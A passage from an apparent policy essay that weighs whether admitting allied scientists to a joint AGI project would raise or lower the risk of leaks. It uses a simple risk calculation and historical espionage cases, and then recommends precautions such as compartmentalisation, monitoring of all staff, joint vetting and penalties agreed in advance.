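with allies: 3,000*p* + 30*a*

without allies: 3,000(*p* + *d*)

The American risk *p* appears on both sides and cancels out. Admitting allies adds leaks only if

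30*a* > 3,000*d*, or *a* > 100*d*

For exclusion to reduce the total risk, the yearly risk from each allied insider would have to be more than 100 times the *rise* in yearly risk per American that exclusion would cause. The 100 is the ratio of American to allied staff. With 300 allied insiders, the ratio would be 10.

| Rise in yearly risk per American if allies stay out (*d*) | Extra American leaks in ten years | Yearly risk per allied insider at which admission starts to add leaks (*a*) |
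|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 100 |

Nobody knows *a* or *d*, but history rules out some combinations. Three of the five French scientists in the Montreal laboratory took part in the decision to tell Charles de Gaulle about the bomb, about a year and a half after the work moved there. That is a leak rate of roughly 40% per person per year. If allied insiders leaked at that rate, exclusion would reduce leaks unless it caused at least 12 extra American leaks a year. Herbig counted 209 American spies since 1947, an average of about three a year across the whole country and all foreign governments. But insiders from an admitted ally should leak at a much lower rate, because the ally, unlike wartime France, would have an official way to learn about the project.

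The calculation treats all leaks as equally harmful, but some would do more harm than others. If compartments limited the average loss from an allied insider to a fifth of the loss from an American, the allied risk would have to be 500 times *d* before admitting allies did more harm than excluding them. If allied insiders held the most sensitive research posts, the threshold could fall below 100 times *d*.

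It also leaves out hacking, bugging and distillation, which an excluded ally might step up. It doesn't include the know-how that allied scientists would lawfully take home, or the chips and talent that allies could bring. It doesn't account for repeated thefts either, although a second theft of the same secret by the same government adds little harm.

The weakest assumption may be that admitting allies makes Americans less likely to spy. Kim met his handler at an official meeting between allies. A joint project would create thousands of such meetings, and some allied officials might use them to look for recruits. If the meetings increased spying more than the weaker motive reduced it, *d* would be negative, and admitting allies would add leaks even if every allied insider were loyal to the project.

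### Precautions that the cases support

The lesson with the broadest support is to compartmentalize information, so that people can see only what their jobs require. Pollard and Kim both took papers that they did not need for their jobs, and a manager of media partnerships at Twitter could look up dissidents' private details. In an AGI project, compartments would protect weights better than they would protect research, because other researchers can work out withheld findings themselves. Bertrand Goldschmidt's group did this during the Manhattan Project with the plutonium chemistry that General Groves had withheld.

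The project should also watch all its staff in the same way, since most of the known agents inside the US government were Americans. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency monitored insiders for unusual behaviour. The agency also commissioned independent audits and required two people to approve sensitive actions. Such monitoring might have caught Ding, who uploaded files for about eleven months. It would need to cover the people who do the monitoring too, because Laatsch worked in an office that looked for insider threats.

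Allied staff who face the same checks as their American colleagues also have less to resent than the French scientists did. But strict rules would deter some recruits. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota.

Alzabarah's escape suggests that when a company finds suspicious activity, it should also cut off the person's access and call the FBI before confronting anyone.

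The Klaus Fuchs case supports checking an ally's vetting rather than relying on its assurance. But American checks are not always better. Harris and Harris found that ordinary US clearances do not use native-language searches of foreign sources, or much of the public information available online. An ally's security service knows the local language and records, so a joint check would probably find more than either country could alone. It would mainly catch people spying for third countries, not officials loyal to the ally.

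The case for agreed penalties rests more on inference, because none of the governments caught spying had accepted a penalty in advance. Each time, Washington had to decide how to respond when it badly wanted to keep the ally's cooperation. Governments could instead agree on penalties before joining an AGI project. Allied insiders could give up diplomatic immunity for their work there, so that American courts could try them while they were in the country. A government caught stealing could lose its research posts for a fixed period but keep its use of the finished model, so that the punishment did not give it a new reason to steal. It could also agree to dismiss the officers responsible, much as Aviem Sella lost his command.

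Allies would probably ask for the same terms in return, since the United States spies on them too. A penalty works only if someone proves the theft, which would be very difficult if a scientist memorized the secret and left with it.
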